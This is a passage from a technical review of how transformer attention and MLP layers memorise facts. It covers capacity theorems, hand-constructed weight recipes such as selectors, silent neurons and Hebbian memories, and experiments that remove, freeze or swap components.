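This solution needs the same total head dimension, and d must be at least as large as both R and D, the largest number of answers to any one relation. If R is at least D, the number of attention parameters is proportional to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors, which is as good as the MLP. If D is larger, the solution uses parameters less efficiently. For example, with 100,000 subjects, 10 relations and 1,000 answers per relation, there are a million facts, but attention needs on the order of 100 million parameters. With an MLP, d no longer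 has to grow with the number of answers, so the attention layer can be much smaller.

Nichani and colleagues trained transformers of many shapes on this task. The number of facts stored at 99% accuracy grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, and more attention parameters could make up for a smaller MLP as long as the attention layer was not too small. These results confirm the scaling but don't show that training finds the weights used in the proofs.

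Nichani and colleagues' proof about training covers a simpler model, with perpendicular embeddings, no softmax and no MLP. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives this model's loss to zero. When subjects greatly outnumber relations, training first passes through a stage in which the model uses only the relation, so it answers a prompt about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. The researchers regard this as a form of hallucination.

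### When relations share answers

Real relations often share answers. Suppose one person was born in Paris and died in London, and another was born in London and died in Paris. These four facts form the crossed table that a model cannot store by adding separate contributions from the person and the relation. In the attention-only solution, Paris and London would each get one point from the person and one from the relation, so they would tie.

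*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives an MLP that breaks such ties with the activation function σ(x) = x². In the paper's setting, all embeddings are perpendicular unit vectors, and each relation gives every subject a different answer. The MLP has one neuron for each pair of a subject and an answer. The neuron's input direction is the subject's vector plus the vectors of all relations that link the two, and its output direction is the answer's vector.

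If the input is the sum of a subject's vector and a relation's vector, the right answer has one neuron that matches both and receives an input of 2. Each wrong answer has two neurons that receive an input of 1. One matches the subject, and the other matches the relation because it belongs to the subject for which this answer is correct.

| Answer | Inputs to its neurons | Score without σ | Score with σ(x) = x² |
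|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Any wrong one | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

Without the activation function, all the answers tie. Squaring gives the right answer twice the score of any other.

Two more neurons per pair let the same layer recover the relation from the subject and answer, or the subject from the relation and answer. The weights are small whole numbers, so the layer doesn't need high numerical precision, but with 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and 10 relations, it uses three million neurons to store 10,000 facts. Huang and colleagues chose this construction for its simplicity and point to the one by Nichani and colleagues as more efficient.

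The theorem also assumes that this MLP stays frozen while part of a single attention head is trained to use it on prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model has to name the relation and then the answer, and it reaches 99% accuracy after seeing far fewer examples than there are stored facts. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can train attention to use such a memory, but not that it can build one. In the paper's experiments, the same attention pattern also emerged with a pretrained MLP.

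### Storing the facts in the embeddings

The theorems of Nichani and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues are for given embeddings. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead treat the embeddings as adjustable parameters, which changes what the MLP has to do. In their task, each of S subjects has one answer for each of R relations, and all relations share the same pool of S answers.

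Their solution gives each answer a code of 6 log₂ S entries, all 1 or −1, and builds each subject's embedding by stacking the codes of its R answers. The embedding has one more entry, which is zero for subjects and holds the relation's number for relations. Attention weights the two tokens equally, which delivers the whole stack along with the number j of the relation. The MLP then only has to select block j. It computes a gate g = 2|j − ℓ| for each block ℓ and applies this function to each entry v of the block:

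ReLU(v − g) − ReLU(−v − g)

The function returns v for the right block, where g is 0, and returns 0 for any other block, where g is at least 2. The MLP needs three layers for this, with a width proportional to R log S, so the width grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects. But the facts still take up space in the embedding table, which holds about 6R log₂ S numbers per subject, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar to that of earlier constructions.

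A second version does without even this small MLP by using R attention heads, one per relation. Each head attends from the relation token to the subject if the relation is its own, and otherwise to the relation token itself, so only the right head copies its block. The softmax does the selection here, which works cleanly only when the attention scores are large. No selection is needed if no two relations share an answer and no two subjects do either. The subject's code then fills one part of the vector and the relation's code another, their sum is the answer's embedding, and a linear read-out gets every fact right.

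Trained models reach something similar to the first solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall of 16 relations, far fewer than the theorem's 1,153. With embeddings frozen at random values, the models needed at least 512. When the researchers varied the number of subjects, S, the required dimension grew with log S for trainable embeddings. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to S if the MLP had a fixed width, and to √S if the width grew with d.

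They then tested whether the trained MLP had become a general selector. They drew a new set of random facts, computed subject embeddings that encoded the new answers, and left the MLP unchanged. The model recalled the new facts with substantial accuracy without retraining, which would be impossible if the MLP stored the old facts as a lookup table.

The errors of models that were too small are also consistent with this explanation. With 24 to 48 dimensions and 16 relations, 78–84% of errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Models with frozen embeddings made such errors much less often at similar accuracy.

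The solution fits single-token subjects best. "Michael Jordan" has no row in an embedding table, so earlier layers would have to build a vector for the full name, which again requires combining tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such vectors in pretrained models by training linear maps from a subject's internal vector to the output direction of its answer. On a public set of facts that the models knew, the maps ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time at the best layer, about three quarters of the way through the network. Always guessing the most common answer scored 14–18%. Linear maps can therefore recover some of the answers, but the experiment doesn't show that the models themselves retrieve answers linearly.

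Chained questions, such as who the mother of someone's wife is, require much larger embeddings if the model relies on embeddings to store the facts. To answer a k-step question in one pass, the subject's embedding must hold an answer for every chain of k relations. With 10 relations and three steps, it needs 1,000 blocks instead of 10. A model with small embeddings can look up one step per layer, but its MLPs need a width proportional to SR. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, one layer and roughly the original 10 blocks are enough, because each new token brings in its own embedding.

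### Attention alone on arbitrary contexts

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025) proved in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* that a one-layer transformer without an MLP can rank the right next token first for any set of K + d contexts, where K is the total head dimension. They make no assumptions about subjects and relations. The contexts can be any length, and their answers can be arbitrary.

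For each context, the heads' outputs and the current token's vector form a list of K + d numbers. If these lists are linearly independent across the K + d contexts, an output matrix can map each list to any desired vector. With fixed attention weights, the lists would often be dependent, as in the four-fact table, but Dana and colleagues prove that softmax attention makes them independent for some choice of embeddings and weights.

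The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. It uses embedding entries that satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and it doesn't limit the precision needed, which could be a serious problem. To show that two dimensions are enough for any number of associations, Dana and colleagues place the tokens' output vectors evenly around a circle. With 50,000 tokens, the correct token's score is only about 8 billionths higher than its neighbours' scores. Increasing that difference to 1 would require weights more than 100 million times larger.

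The guarantee is modest at realistic dimensions. A layer of GPT-3's size has K = d = 12,288, so the guarantee covers 24,576 contexts with about 604 million attention parameters. The number of parameters per context is high largely because the proof fixes all d entries of the output vector for each context, although a correct ranking requires much less.

Dana and colleagues trained models on the 2,500 possible two-token prompts from a 50-token vocabulary, each assigned a random next token. Accuracy grew linearly with the number of heads, as the theorem suggests, but faster than it guarantees. At equal numbers of parameters, attention-only models were more accurate than models with one head and an MLP. This also held with larger embeddings and with five layers.

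Dana and colleagues explain this by saying that MLPs are harder to optimise and hadn't reached their full potential when the attention-only models had finished learning. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. Their learning rate started at 0.1, 100 times the Adam optimiser's usual default, which may have suited one design better than the other. Nichani and colleagues, who chose the best of three much lower rates, found that models with MLPs stored facts in proportion to their size, though on a different task. Dana and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention heads generally memorise worse than MLPs once optimisation problems are set aside. Their experiment doesn't support that claim, nor does it establish that attention has the greater capacity.

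### The cost of exact probabilities

The theorems above only require the right token to rank first. *Upper and lower memory capacity bounds of transformers for next-token prediction* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024) instead considers models that must match the whole probability distribution over next tokens, which can differ for every context. With a vocabulary of ω tokens, a distribution has ω − 1 free numbers, so a model with k parameters can match arbitrary distributions for at most k/(ω − 1) contexts. This limit applies at any depth, as long as the outputs change smoothly with the parameters. For a model with 175 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 3.5 million contexts.

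Madden and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can reach this limit up to a constant factor. In their construction, the embeddings are single numbers, and one attention head turns each context into a different non-zero number. The MLP has at least one neuron per context and turns each of these numbers into a list of activations. The lists are linearly independent, so the output weights can be chosen to produce any required distributions. A fixed weighted average of the tokens works just as well as attention, so all of the storage is in the MLP.

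The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, and the single numbers that represent different contexts could be extremely close together. Madden and colleagues report numerical evidence that training can reach the lowest possible loss with about the minimum number of parameters.

The MLP in this construction also writes directly to the logits, whereas in a standard transformer its output first passes through the d-dimensional residual stream. Dana and colleagues prove that if d is less than ω − 1, the network cannot produce some sets of distributions, whatever it computes before the read-out. If it only has to rank one chosen token first for each context, two dimensions are enough.

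### Fewer parameters, more bits

Some theorems show that a network can store N facts with far fewer than N parameters. Nichani and colleagues cite several, including one by Kajitsuka and Sato in *Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024), in which about √N parameters store N arbitrary labels. Each parameter then needs about √N bits. A million labels would take roughly 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, while language models typically use 16 bits or fewer per parameter.

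The savings disappear when memory is measured in bits. Nichani and colleagues prove that any memory needs at least N log₂ M bits to recall N facts perfectly if each answer is drawn at random from M possibilities. This limit holds with or without an MLP. They also describe the √N constructions as unwieldy and impossible to learn at low precision, whereas their own linear memory needs only a few bits per weight and comes within logarithmic factors of the limit.

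## Memorising networks with weights written by hand

Anyone who fully understood how an MLP stores facts could write down its weights without gradient descent and match a trained network of the same size. The capacity theorems leave out constants, so they don't establish a match at equal size, and in experiments the MLP construction of Nichani and colleagues needs far more parameters than a trained network. More recent recipes do better. If the layer has more neurons than there are first tokens, a short recipe gives weights that store any possible table. For narrower layers, the best published recipes still fall several times short of training, and those that come closest rely heavily on a numerical solver.

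### One neuron for each first token

Suppose each fact consists of two tokens and an answer, and each token adds a fixed amount to every neuron's input. The model doesn't need attention, because summing the two tokens' contributions works at least as well on this task. The table below has three answers, and its top left corner is the crossed pattern that additive logits cannot store.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
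|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | X | Y | Z |
| a₂ | Y | X | X |
| a₃ | Z | Z | Y |

Number the answers X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 3. The layer has one selector neuron for each first token, plus a constant neuron that is always active. The first token adds 0 to its own selector and −3 to the others, which is enough to silence them. The second token adds to each selector the number of the answer in that selector's row. For b₁, these numbers are 1, 2 and 3, which is the b₁ column read from top to bottom. The prompt a₂, b₁ then gives:

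| Neuron | From a₂ | From b₁ | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector for a₁ | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Selector for a₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Selector for a₃ | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The selectors' activations add up to h = 2, which is the number of the right answer, Y. The output weights turn h into a logit for each answer c:

logit of c = 2c·h − c²

For the answer numbered c, every selector has an output weight of 2c and the constant neuron has an output weight of −c². The answer's logit is therefore 2ch − c², which equals h² − (h − c)². Since h² is the same for all answers, the answer whose number is closest to h has the highest logit. For h = 2, the logits of X, Y and Z are 3, 4 and 3. Every logit rises steadily with h, but Y's can be the highest at middle values of h because it rises faster than X's and more slowly than Z's.

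With 1,000 first tokens, 1,000 second tokens and 1,000 answers, the recipe stores all million facts using 1,001 neurons and about three million weights. This is close to the limit set by counting bits. However, the right answer's logit is always only 1 higher than the next highest, while the logits can be as large as a million. The weights therefore need more precision than language models normally have.

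Training is unlikely to find this solution. Only two neurons, the selector and the constant, are active for any one fact, whereas trained networks spread each fact over many neurons. The recipe also fails when there are fewer neurons than first tokens, because some first tokens then have no selector.

### Each neuron fills in part of the table

A selector stores one row of the table. With fewer neurons than rows, each neuron has to contribute to several rows. Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) examines this case with tables of random bits. The model adds the embeddings of two tokens, passes the sum through one MLP and predicts whether the table has a 0 or a 1 for that pair.

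For first token a and second token b, a neuron's activation is ReLU(p(a) + q(b) + c). Each neuron's activations for all pairs form a table, and the output layer computes a weighted sum of these tables. In Boris the Brave's example, two neurons are enough for a 3 × 3 table. Each group of three digits below gives the values for b₁, b₂ and b₃.

| First token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
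| a₁ | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| a₂ | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| a₃ | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 |

Both neurons have a bias of −1. Neuron 1 receives 1 from each of a₁, a₃, b₁ and b₃, so it fires only when both tokens are among these four. Neuron 2 receives 1 from each of a₁, a₂ and b₂. Each neuron is an AND gate like the one for Michael Jordan, but neuron 1 covers four pairs and neuron 2 covers two.

A neuron cannot produce an arbitrary table of activations, because with m possible tokens in each position, 2m + 1 numbers determine all m² of its activations. Writing the weights by hand therefore requires finding a small set of these constrained tables that add up to the target.

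Boris the Brave trained networks with random embeddings and about as many neurons as embedding dimensions. They reached zero loss once they had about half as many parameters as the table had entries, or about 2 bits per parameter. At this rate, a 100 × 100 table takes 5,000 parameters, or about 25 neurons if every token has its own weight to every neuron. The best hand-written construction reached 1.58 bits per parameter.

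The trained weights were messier than the example, with fractional values, neurons that subtract as well as add, and a solution spread over all the neurons. Boris the Brave could not explain exactly how these weights reach 2 bits. Cover's count gives the same figure for a linear classifier, two random labels per weight, but his argument doesn't apply to an MLP's input weights.

### Answers that win by silence

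A network with many answers and few neurons has to let answers share neurons. One way is to assign each answer a different set of several neurons. The input weights keep all of an answer's neurons silent for every fact with that answer and make them fire as often as possible for other facts. Each neuron has an output weight of −1 to the answers it is assigned to and 0 to the rest. The right answer's logit is then exactly 0, and a wrong answer's logit is negative if at least one of its neurons fires.

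Inactive neurons are a more reliable signal than active ones here, because ReLU turns every negative input into exactly 0, while active neurons vary in strength. If the network favoured answers with active neurons, it could choose a wrong answer with a few strong ones over the right answer with many weak ones.

Suppose that X is the right answer for (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₃) but not for the other six pairs in a 3 × 3 table. No single neuron can be silent for exactly these three, since a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₃ again form the crossed pattern. Two neurons with these input weights are enough:

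| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The activations of neurons 1 and 2, in that order, are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| a₃ | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |

Only the three X facts leave both neurons silent. Neuron 1 is also silent for (a₁, b₃), but neuron 2 fires there and rules X out.

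In larger networks, a simple procedure sets the input weights one neuron at a time. It lists all facts whose answers use the neuron and gives −1 to the tokens that occur most often in the list. If a listed fact contains none of these tokens, both of its tokens get 0. All remaining tokens get +1. The weights of the two tokens in a listed fact therefore never add up to more than 0, so the neuron is inactive for every listed fact.

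### How far the hand-written weights fall short

For random facts and a layer with fewer neurons than tokens, trained networks store about 9.7 times as many facts at 90% accuracy as networks of the same shape built with the silent-neuron recipe. This ratio stays nearly constant as the networks grow, but at 100% accuracy it increases with size and reaches about 27. One likely reason is that the recipe usually, but not always, prevents accidental silences. With a million facts and a thousand answers, there are about a billion pairs of a fact and a wrong answer, and 100% accuracy requires that none of these pairs has all its neurons silent.

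Much of the shortfall comes from the output weights. If gradient descent trains these while the hand-written input weights stay fixed, the gap narrows to a factor of about 3.5 at both levels of accuracy. Networks with random input weights and trained output weights do much worse, so the procedure for choosing the input weights helps.

The hand-written weights also partly resemble trained ones. When a trained network has to store only as many facts as the recipe can, its input weights cluster around a negative value, zero and a positive value, but these clusters blur together when the network stores as many facts as it can hold. The activations differ more clearly. Trained networks appear to mark answers with patterns of active neurons, whereas the recipe uses silent ones, so training probably finds a different method.

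In August 2026, AI agents were reported to have found hand-written solutions that match or slightly beat trained networks, but the solutions had not yet been published or fully checked. Even if the claim holds up, equal performance won't show that trained networks work the same way, because very different weights can store the same number of facts. So the agents' next task was to find solutions whose weights and activations also resemble those of trained networks.

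### Solving for the weights

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, use a gated MLP of the same type as SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = D E (σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry. G sets the gates, which determine how far each neuron is open, and A sets the values that pass through them. E adds up groups of neurons, and D expands the result to the size of the residual stream.

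The simplest case in the paper resembles the selector recipe. The vector for a pair of tokens (i, j) has 1 in entry i, −1 in entry j and 0 everywhere else. With one neuron per entry and ReLU gates, only neuron i's gate opens, and the value that passes through it is A[i, i] − A[i, j]. Setting A[i, i] to 0 and A[i, j] to minus the desired number makes the neuron output that number. So a layer with d neurons can return any chosen number for each of the d(d − 1) pairs.

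For most other vectors, many gates are partly open at once, so copying the weights straight from the table doesn't work. Dugan and colleagues instead choose the gate weights at random and keep them fixed. The output for each key is then a sum of entries of A, each multiplied by a known number, so each fact gives one linear equation. A layer with h neurons has d·h unknown entries in A. If this is at least the number of facts, the equations have a solution for any desired outputs and almost any keys. (The proof requires a smooth, non-polynomial activation function, though a variant covers ReLU.) For example, with 100-dimensional keys, a layer needs 100 neurons to return one number for each of 10,000 facts.

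The selector recipe could identify an answer by a single number because its output weights could be chosen freely. Here, the answers' vectors are already fixed, and the MLP's output must have a larger dot product with the right one than with any other. Reproducing all d entries of an answer's vector would take d copies of the layer. Dugan and colleagues avoid this by giving each answer a short code. The gated neurons return the code exactly, and a random matrix D expands it into an approximation of the answer's vector. Random matrices roughly preserve dot products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so the code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. The total number of parameters therefore grows at the lowest rate possible under a bit-counting argument.

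On random embeddings, the construction needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than that of Nichani and colleagues but about 20 times more than a trained MLP. Dugan and colleagues then kept the short codes but used gradient descent to train both the part that produces them and the part that expands them, which reduced the gap with the trained MLP to about 4 times. Splitting the work between these two parts therefore accounts for at most a factor of about 4, and most of the gap comes from how the construction picks the weights. In preliminary trials on the two-token task, an adapted version of this construction beat the silent-neuron recipe, even with trained output weights, but fell well short of a fully trained network.

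### Facts as a sum of outer products

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a recipe with no equations to solve:

1. Fill two matrices, A and G, with random numbers.
2. For each key k, compute the features φ(k) = Ak ⊙ Gk, one number per neuron.
3. For each fact, form the outer product of the answer's vector and the key's features, and add these up to get the output matrix B.
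4. Use Bφ(x) as the MLP.

This is the linear associative memory again, with φ(k) in place of k. It is also called a Hebbian memory, after a theory of learning in the brain. For a query q, the output is:

MLP(q) = Σₓ (φ(kₓ) · φ(q)) u(f(x))

Here kₓ is the key for input x, and u(f(x)) is the vector of its answer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues' plain-language summary, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, describes this as a soft lookup. The layer compares the query with every stored key and returns a sum of the answers, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query.

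The random features help because they square the similarities. For a random vector a, the average of (a·k)(a·q) is k·q. Each neuron multiplies two independent projections, so the average becomes (k·q)². Squaring suppresses noise, as in the construction of Nichani and colleagues, which also raises similarities to a power but is more complicated.

A finite number of neurons gives only an approximation of the square, with an error of about 1/√m for m neurons. In a rough calculation, N facts then add noise of about √(2N/(md)) to the right answer's lead over a rival. For 100,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, an MLP with 10,000 neurons reduces the typical noise from a single matrix's 0.45 to about 0.14, which should be low enough to get every fact right. Garcia and colleagues prove a version of this for the worst fact in the table:

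smallest lead ≥ 1 − C·√(N log N/(md))

C is an unspecified constant. The lead stays positive if md is large enough compared with N log N, so the number of parameters again grows at the optimal rate. This parameter count is for weights that are exact real numbers, and limited precision adds another logarithmic factor to the number of bits.

Two refinements are more efficient in practice than the plain recipe. The first fits the output weights B by least squares, which corrects for overlaps between the features. The second also fits A and G by least squares, and it needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP. The plain-language summary gives that figure for Hebbian MLPs in general, but in the paper it applies only to the second refinement.

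For both gated constructions, the gap to a fully trained network shrinks as a solver or gradient descent chooses more of the weights. This weakens hand-coding as a test of understanding. Solving a linear system is a fixed procedure, and we know why it gives the right outputs, but the large matrix it returns may be no easier to read than trained weights.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP of the form Bφ(x) is exactly a Hebbian memory once the features have been corrected for their overlaps. This result is an algebraic identity. The "stored" answers in the proof are whatever the MLP outputs for a list of inputs, and the list can be any set of inputs whose features span all m dimensions, even random inputs that the network has never seen. The theorem is useful for analysing a constructed memory, but it can't be used to identify which facts a trained MLP has stored.

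### When keys or answers are crowded together

Random vectors spread out evenly, but the vectors inside language models cluster in some directions. Clustering makes the task harder because the output has to favour one answer over close neighbours. Dugan and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call decodability (ρ). For each answer, they find the output direction that gives it the largest possible lead over its closest rival, relative to the distance between the two answers' vectors. Decodability is the lowest of these values across all answers.

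The best output direction for an answer can differ from the answer's own vector. If v has length 1 and two answers have the vectors v and 2v, an output of v gives them scores of 1 and 2, so the second ranks first. An output of −v gives them scores of −1 and −2, so the first ranks first. If an answer's vector lies on the line between two others, no output can rank it first, because its score is a weighted average of theirs.

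The construction's parameter count is proportional to 1/ρ², so halving the decodability ρ quadruples the count. Dugan and colleagues tested embeddings with different values of ρ and found that ρ predicted the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs, with an R² above 0.97. Whitening the answers' vectors, which rescales them to spread them evenly, made the constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller.

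The keys' positions barely affect the parameter count in this construction, since the linear equations almost always have an exact solution. In the Hebbian recipe, crowded keys matter as well, because a query also retrieves the answers of similar keys. Garcia and colleagues find that the required number of parameters depends on four factors:

- how much the keys' features overlap
- how much the answers' vectors overlap
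- whether the facts that a query retrieves by mistake also have answers close to the right one
- how strongly the right answer stands out on its own

The first three increase the noise, and the parameter count grows with the square of each. When the researchers squeezed random embeddings towards a single direction, their formula tracked the smallest lead with an R² of at least 0.95. In a separate capacity test on these embeddings, the plain recipe lost its optimal growth rate, while the version that fits all three matrices stayed within 4 to 8 times the size of a trained MLP.

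They also took input and output vectors from the middle MLP of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, while it processed Wikipedia text. For up to 16,384 of these pairs, the number of parameters that the version with fitted output weights needed at 98% accuracy still grew in proportion to N log N. The recipe can therefore handle realistic vectors, but the test doesn't show whether Qwen's own layer stores anything this way.

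### Inside a transformer block

An MLP in a transformer rarely receives the exact key, because attention also picks up traces of other tokens. Both groups test this case with prompts that contain one key among meaningless tokens, where the block has to find the key and return the key's answer.

Garcia and colleagues first trained attention to find keys, then inserted trained MLPs of different widths that stored 2,048 facts. As width increased, the MLP alone soon got every fact right, but the whole block still made errors until the right answers scored well above the wrong ones. For the Hebbian recipe, their theory guarantees correct retrieval of N facts in d dimensions if the error in the query stays below a constant times √(d/(N log N)). Without the constant, this limit is only about 3% of a key's length for 100,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions. The guarantee covers noise in the worst possible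 direction, and random noise should do less harm.

Storing more facts can make an MLP harder for a transformer to use. Dugan and colleagues found that MLPs trained on strongly whitened embeddings stored more facts, but transformers retrieved a smaller share of them. An MLP's steepness, meaning how much its scores can change after a small change in the input, predicted how well a transformer could use it. Two similar keys with different answers force the MLP to be steep, so some of this trade-off is unavoidable.

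To test whether a transformer looks facts up in the MLP, Dugan and colleagues train it around a frozen MLP and then swap in another that stores different answers. If it does, the transformer should give the new answers without further training. Transformers did so with over 99% accuracy, but only after several changes to the standard design. The researchers removed the residual connections, froze the normalisation before the MLP, made the transformer block and the MLP share embeddings, and fixed the attention matrices that transform the retrieved vectors so that the vectors pass through unchanged.

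These restrictions affect the capacity figures. When Garcia and colleagues counted facts by ordinary training accuracy instead of the swap test, transformer blocks stored 2 to 8 times as many facts for the same MLP size with most of the MLPs tested. The accuracy threshold was slightly lower (99% instead of 100%), but the researchers think attention was also storing some of the facts. Under the swap test, the Hebbian version that fits all three matrices needs at most 3 times as many parameters as a trained MLP, a smaller gap than outside the transformer.

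Swapping the MLP also offers a way to edit facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, using a frozen MLP that already stored the pairs. An MLP trained only to rank the right author first was perfectly accurate on its own, but the transformer built around it reached only about 90% accuracy. The transformer reached 99.8% when the MLP had been trained to reproduce each author's whole vector.

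They then changed the author recorded for each of 1,638 books by swapping the MLP for a new one built to store the full revised list. The swap scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success on the changed facts, success on reworded prompts and preservation of the other facts. AlphaEdit, the best of three methods that adjust existing weights, scored 0.55. Both the old and the new MLP in this comparison were trained by gradient descent. With constructed MLPs and twice as many neurons, swapping still scored above 0.98, against 0.85 for the best alternative. The method requires a complete list of the facts in the layer, which nobody has for a pretrained language model.

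## Training experiments that remove, freeze or swap components

When one-layer transformers have to learn random facts, adding an MLP increases the number they learn more than any other design change. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the answer is already in the context or can be found by adding up each token's contribution. These experiments measure what networks learn in training, which can be much less than they could store.

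### Switching each component on and off

The most systematic experiment used the same two-token task as the hand-written networks, in which random pairs of tokens have random answers. There were 32 input tokens, which allow 1,024 pairs. The researchers built a one-layer transformer in which they could switch the MLP, the normalisation, the biases and the residual connection around the MLP on or off, and choose between ReLU and GELU. They also tried three ways of bringing the two tokens together:

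- learned attention, which is a standard attention head
- uniform attention, which always gives both tokens the same weight
- a dual embedding, which has no attention and simply adds one vector for the first token to one for the second

For every combination of settings, they searched for the largest number of facts that the network could learn with the correct answer to each ranked first. At each step of the search, they trained 11 copies from different random starting weights and counted the step as a success if any copy got every fact right. They ran each search four times.

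Networks with an MLP learned 60% to 373% more facts than the same networks without one. The gain was greatest where the MLP's neurons were the only nonlinear part. Some networks with an MLP at the low end of the range had learned all 1,024 pairs, so the true advantage there is probably larger.

Without an MLP or normalisation, the network learned about 208 facts regardless of how it combined the tokens. That is more than three times the 63 facts a table of this size can hold without forming a loop, but loops cause fewer contradictions when there are many possible answers.

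In four searches, learned attention reached 208 facts twice, slightly more once and slightly fewer once. It could in principle have done better, because its weights can depend on both tokens, as in the "keep" and "hold" table, but gradient descent made almost no use of this freedom.

In all other settings, networks with uniform attention learned 8% to 39% more facts than those with learned attention. A learned head can reproduce uniform attention, so the shortfall must come from training. The dual embedding did better still, which is why the hand-written networks could leave attention out.

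The researchers also scaled up both a full transformer and a stripped-down version with only embeddings, ReLU neurons and a read-out. The two stored similar numbers of facts, and these numbers grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

### Normalisation and a configuration that fails

Normalisation increased the number of facts by 79% to 174% in networks without an MLP, but by only 2% to 42% in networks with one. This fits the idea that normalisation and the MLP partly do the same job, since both are nonlinear, but the algebra makes that explanation doubtful. The experiment used RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and adds no constant. This division cannot change which answer ranks first when it comes just before a read-out without a bias.

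The argument covers both uniform attention and the dual embedding. If the read-out has no bias, as the published description specifies, then any table these networks learned with normalisation but no MLP could also be stored with neither. The figure of 208 would then mark the point where training failed and would be weak evidence about capacity. With a bias in the read-out, normalisation could add expressive power, as it did in the XOR construction of Ni and colleagues.

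One group of networks with an MLP did almost as badly as networks without one. Networks in this group used ReLU and normalisation but had no biases and no residual connection around the MLP. Changing any one of these settings returned performance to roughly the normal range, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A commenter on the experiment showed that these networks can store more facts than they learn in training. The commenter trained a network without normalisation on 672 facts and copied its weights into the failing configuration, which used normalisation. The copy got all 672 right, although training had never got that configuration beyond 504. The weights transfer because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Without biases or a residual connection, multiplying the MLP's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so normalisation doesn't change how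 the network ranks the answers.

The commenter then tried changing one setting at a time, using the dual embedding:

| Change to the failing configuration | Most facts learned |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Add a bias to the neurons' inputs | 488 |
| Add a bias to the MLP's output | 1,024 |
| Add a bias to the read-out | 616 |
| Remove normalisation | 832 |
| Replace ReLU with GELU | 888 |

A likely cause is that every neuron is inactive for some facts. For those facts, the MLP outputs exactly zero, all the logits are equal, and ReLU blocks the gradient that could activate the neurons. A bias on the MLP's output would help because the read-out would then receive a nonzero input. But a network without normalisation can get stuck in the same way, and it still learned 832 facts. The commenter guessed that normalisation makes the problem worse by magnifying very small outputs, but hadn't tested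 this.

### Memorising random bits

The two-token task has only one prediction per fact. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) instead trained models to recite whole sequences. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits and trained the models to predict each bit from the ones before it. The sequence of rank k appeared with probability proportional to 1/k, so a few sequences were very common and most were rare.

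A sequence counted as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly on average. This is looser than exact prediction, but 100% accuracy would be impossible. It takes about 17 bits to tell 100,000 random sequences apart, and until then the earlier bits often don't determine the next one, even for a model with perfect memory.

The number of memorised sequences grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Larger models also needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence. This is harder to explain, because it isn't obvious why having more room should let a model store more from each update. The larger models can't have been better at exploiting the structure of language, as they might be with real text, because the sequences were random bits.

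Nguyen and colleagues found that models get better at memorising during training, which they call meta-memorisation. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations to be memorised, with the number falling as k^(−α), where k is the sequence's frequency rank. The exponent α was about 0.7 in 12-layer models and 0.85 in one-layer models. At 0.7, the 100th most common sequence needs about 1/25 as many presentations as the most common one.

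Since rare sequences reach the threshold later in training, this implies that the model stores more per presentation as training goes on. Suppose that a presentation at step t stores an amount proportional to t^β. By step τ, sequence k has then accumulated an amount proportional to τ^(β+1)/k. It reaches the threshold at a step proportional to k^(1−α), which is the number of presentations divided by the sequence's frequency. The accumulated amount must be the same for every sequence at that point, so the powers of k have to cancel:

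(1 − α)(β + 1) = 1, and therefore β = α/(1 − α)

This gives a β of about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. The estimates are rough because β changes quickly as α approaches 1. An α of 0.9, for example, would give a β of 9.

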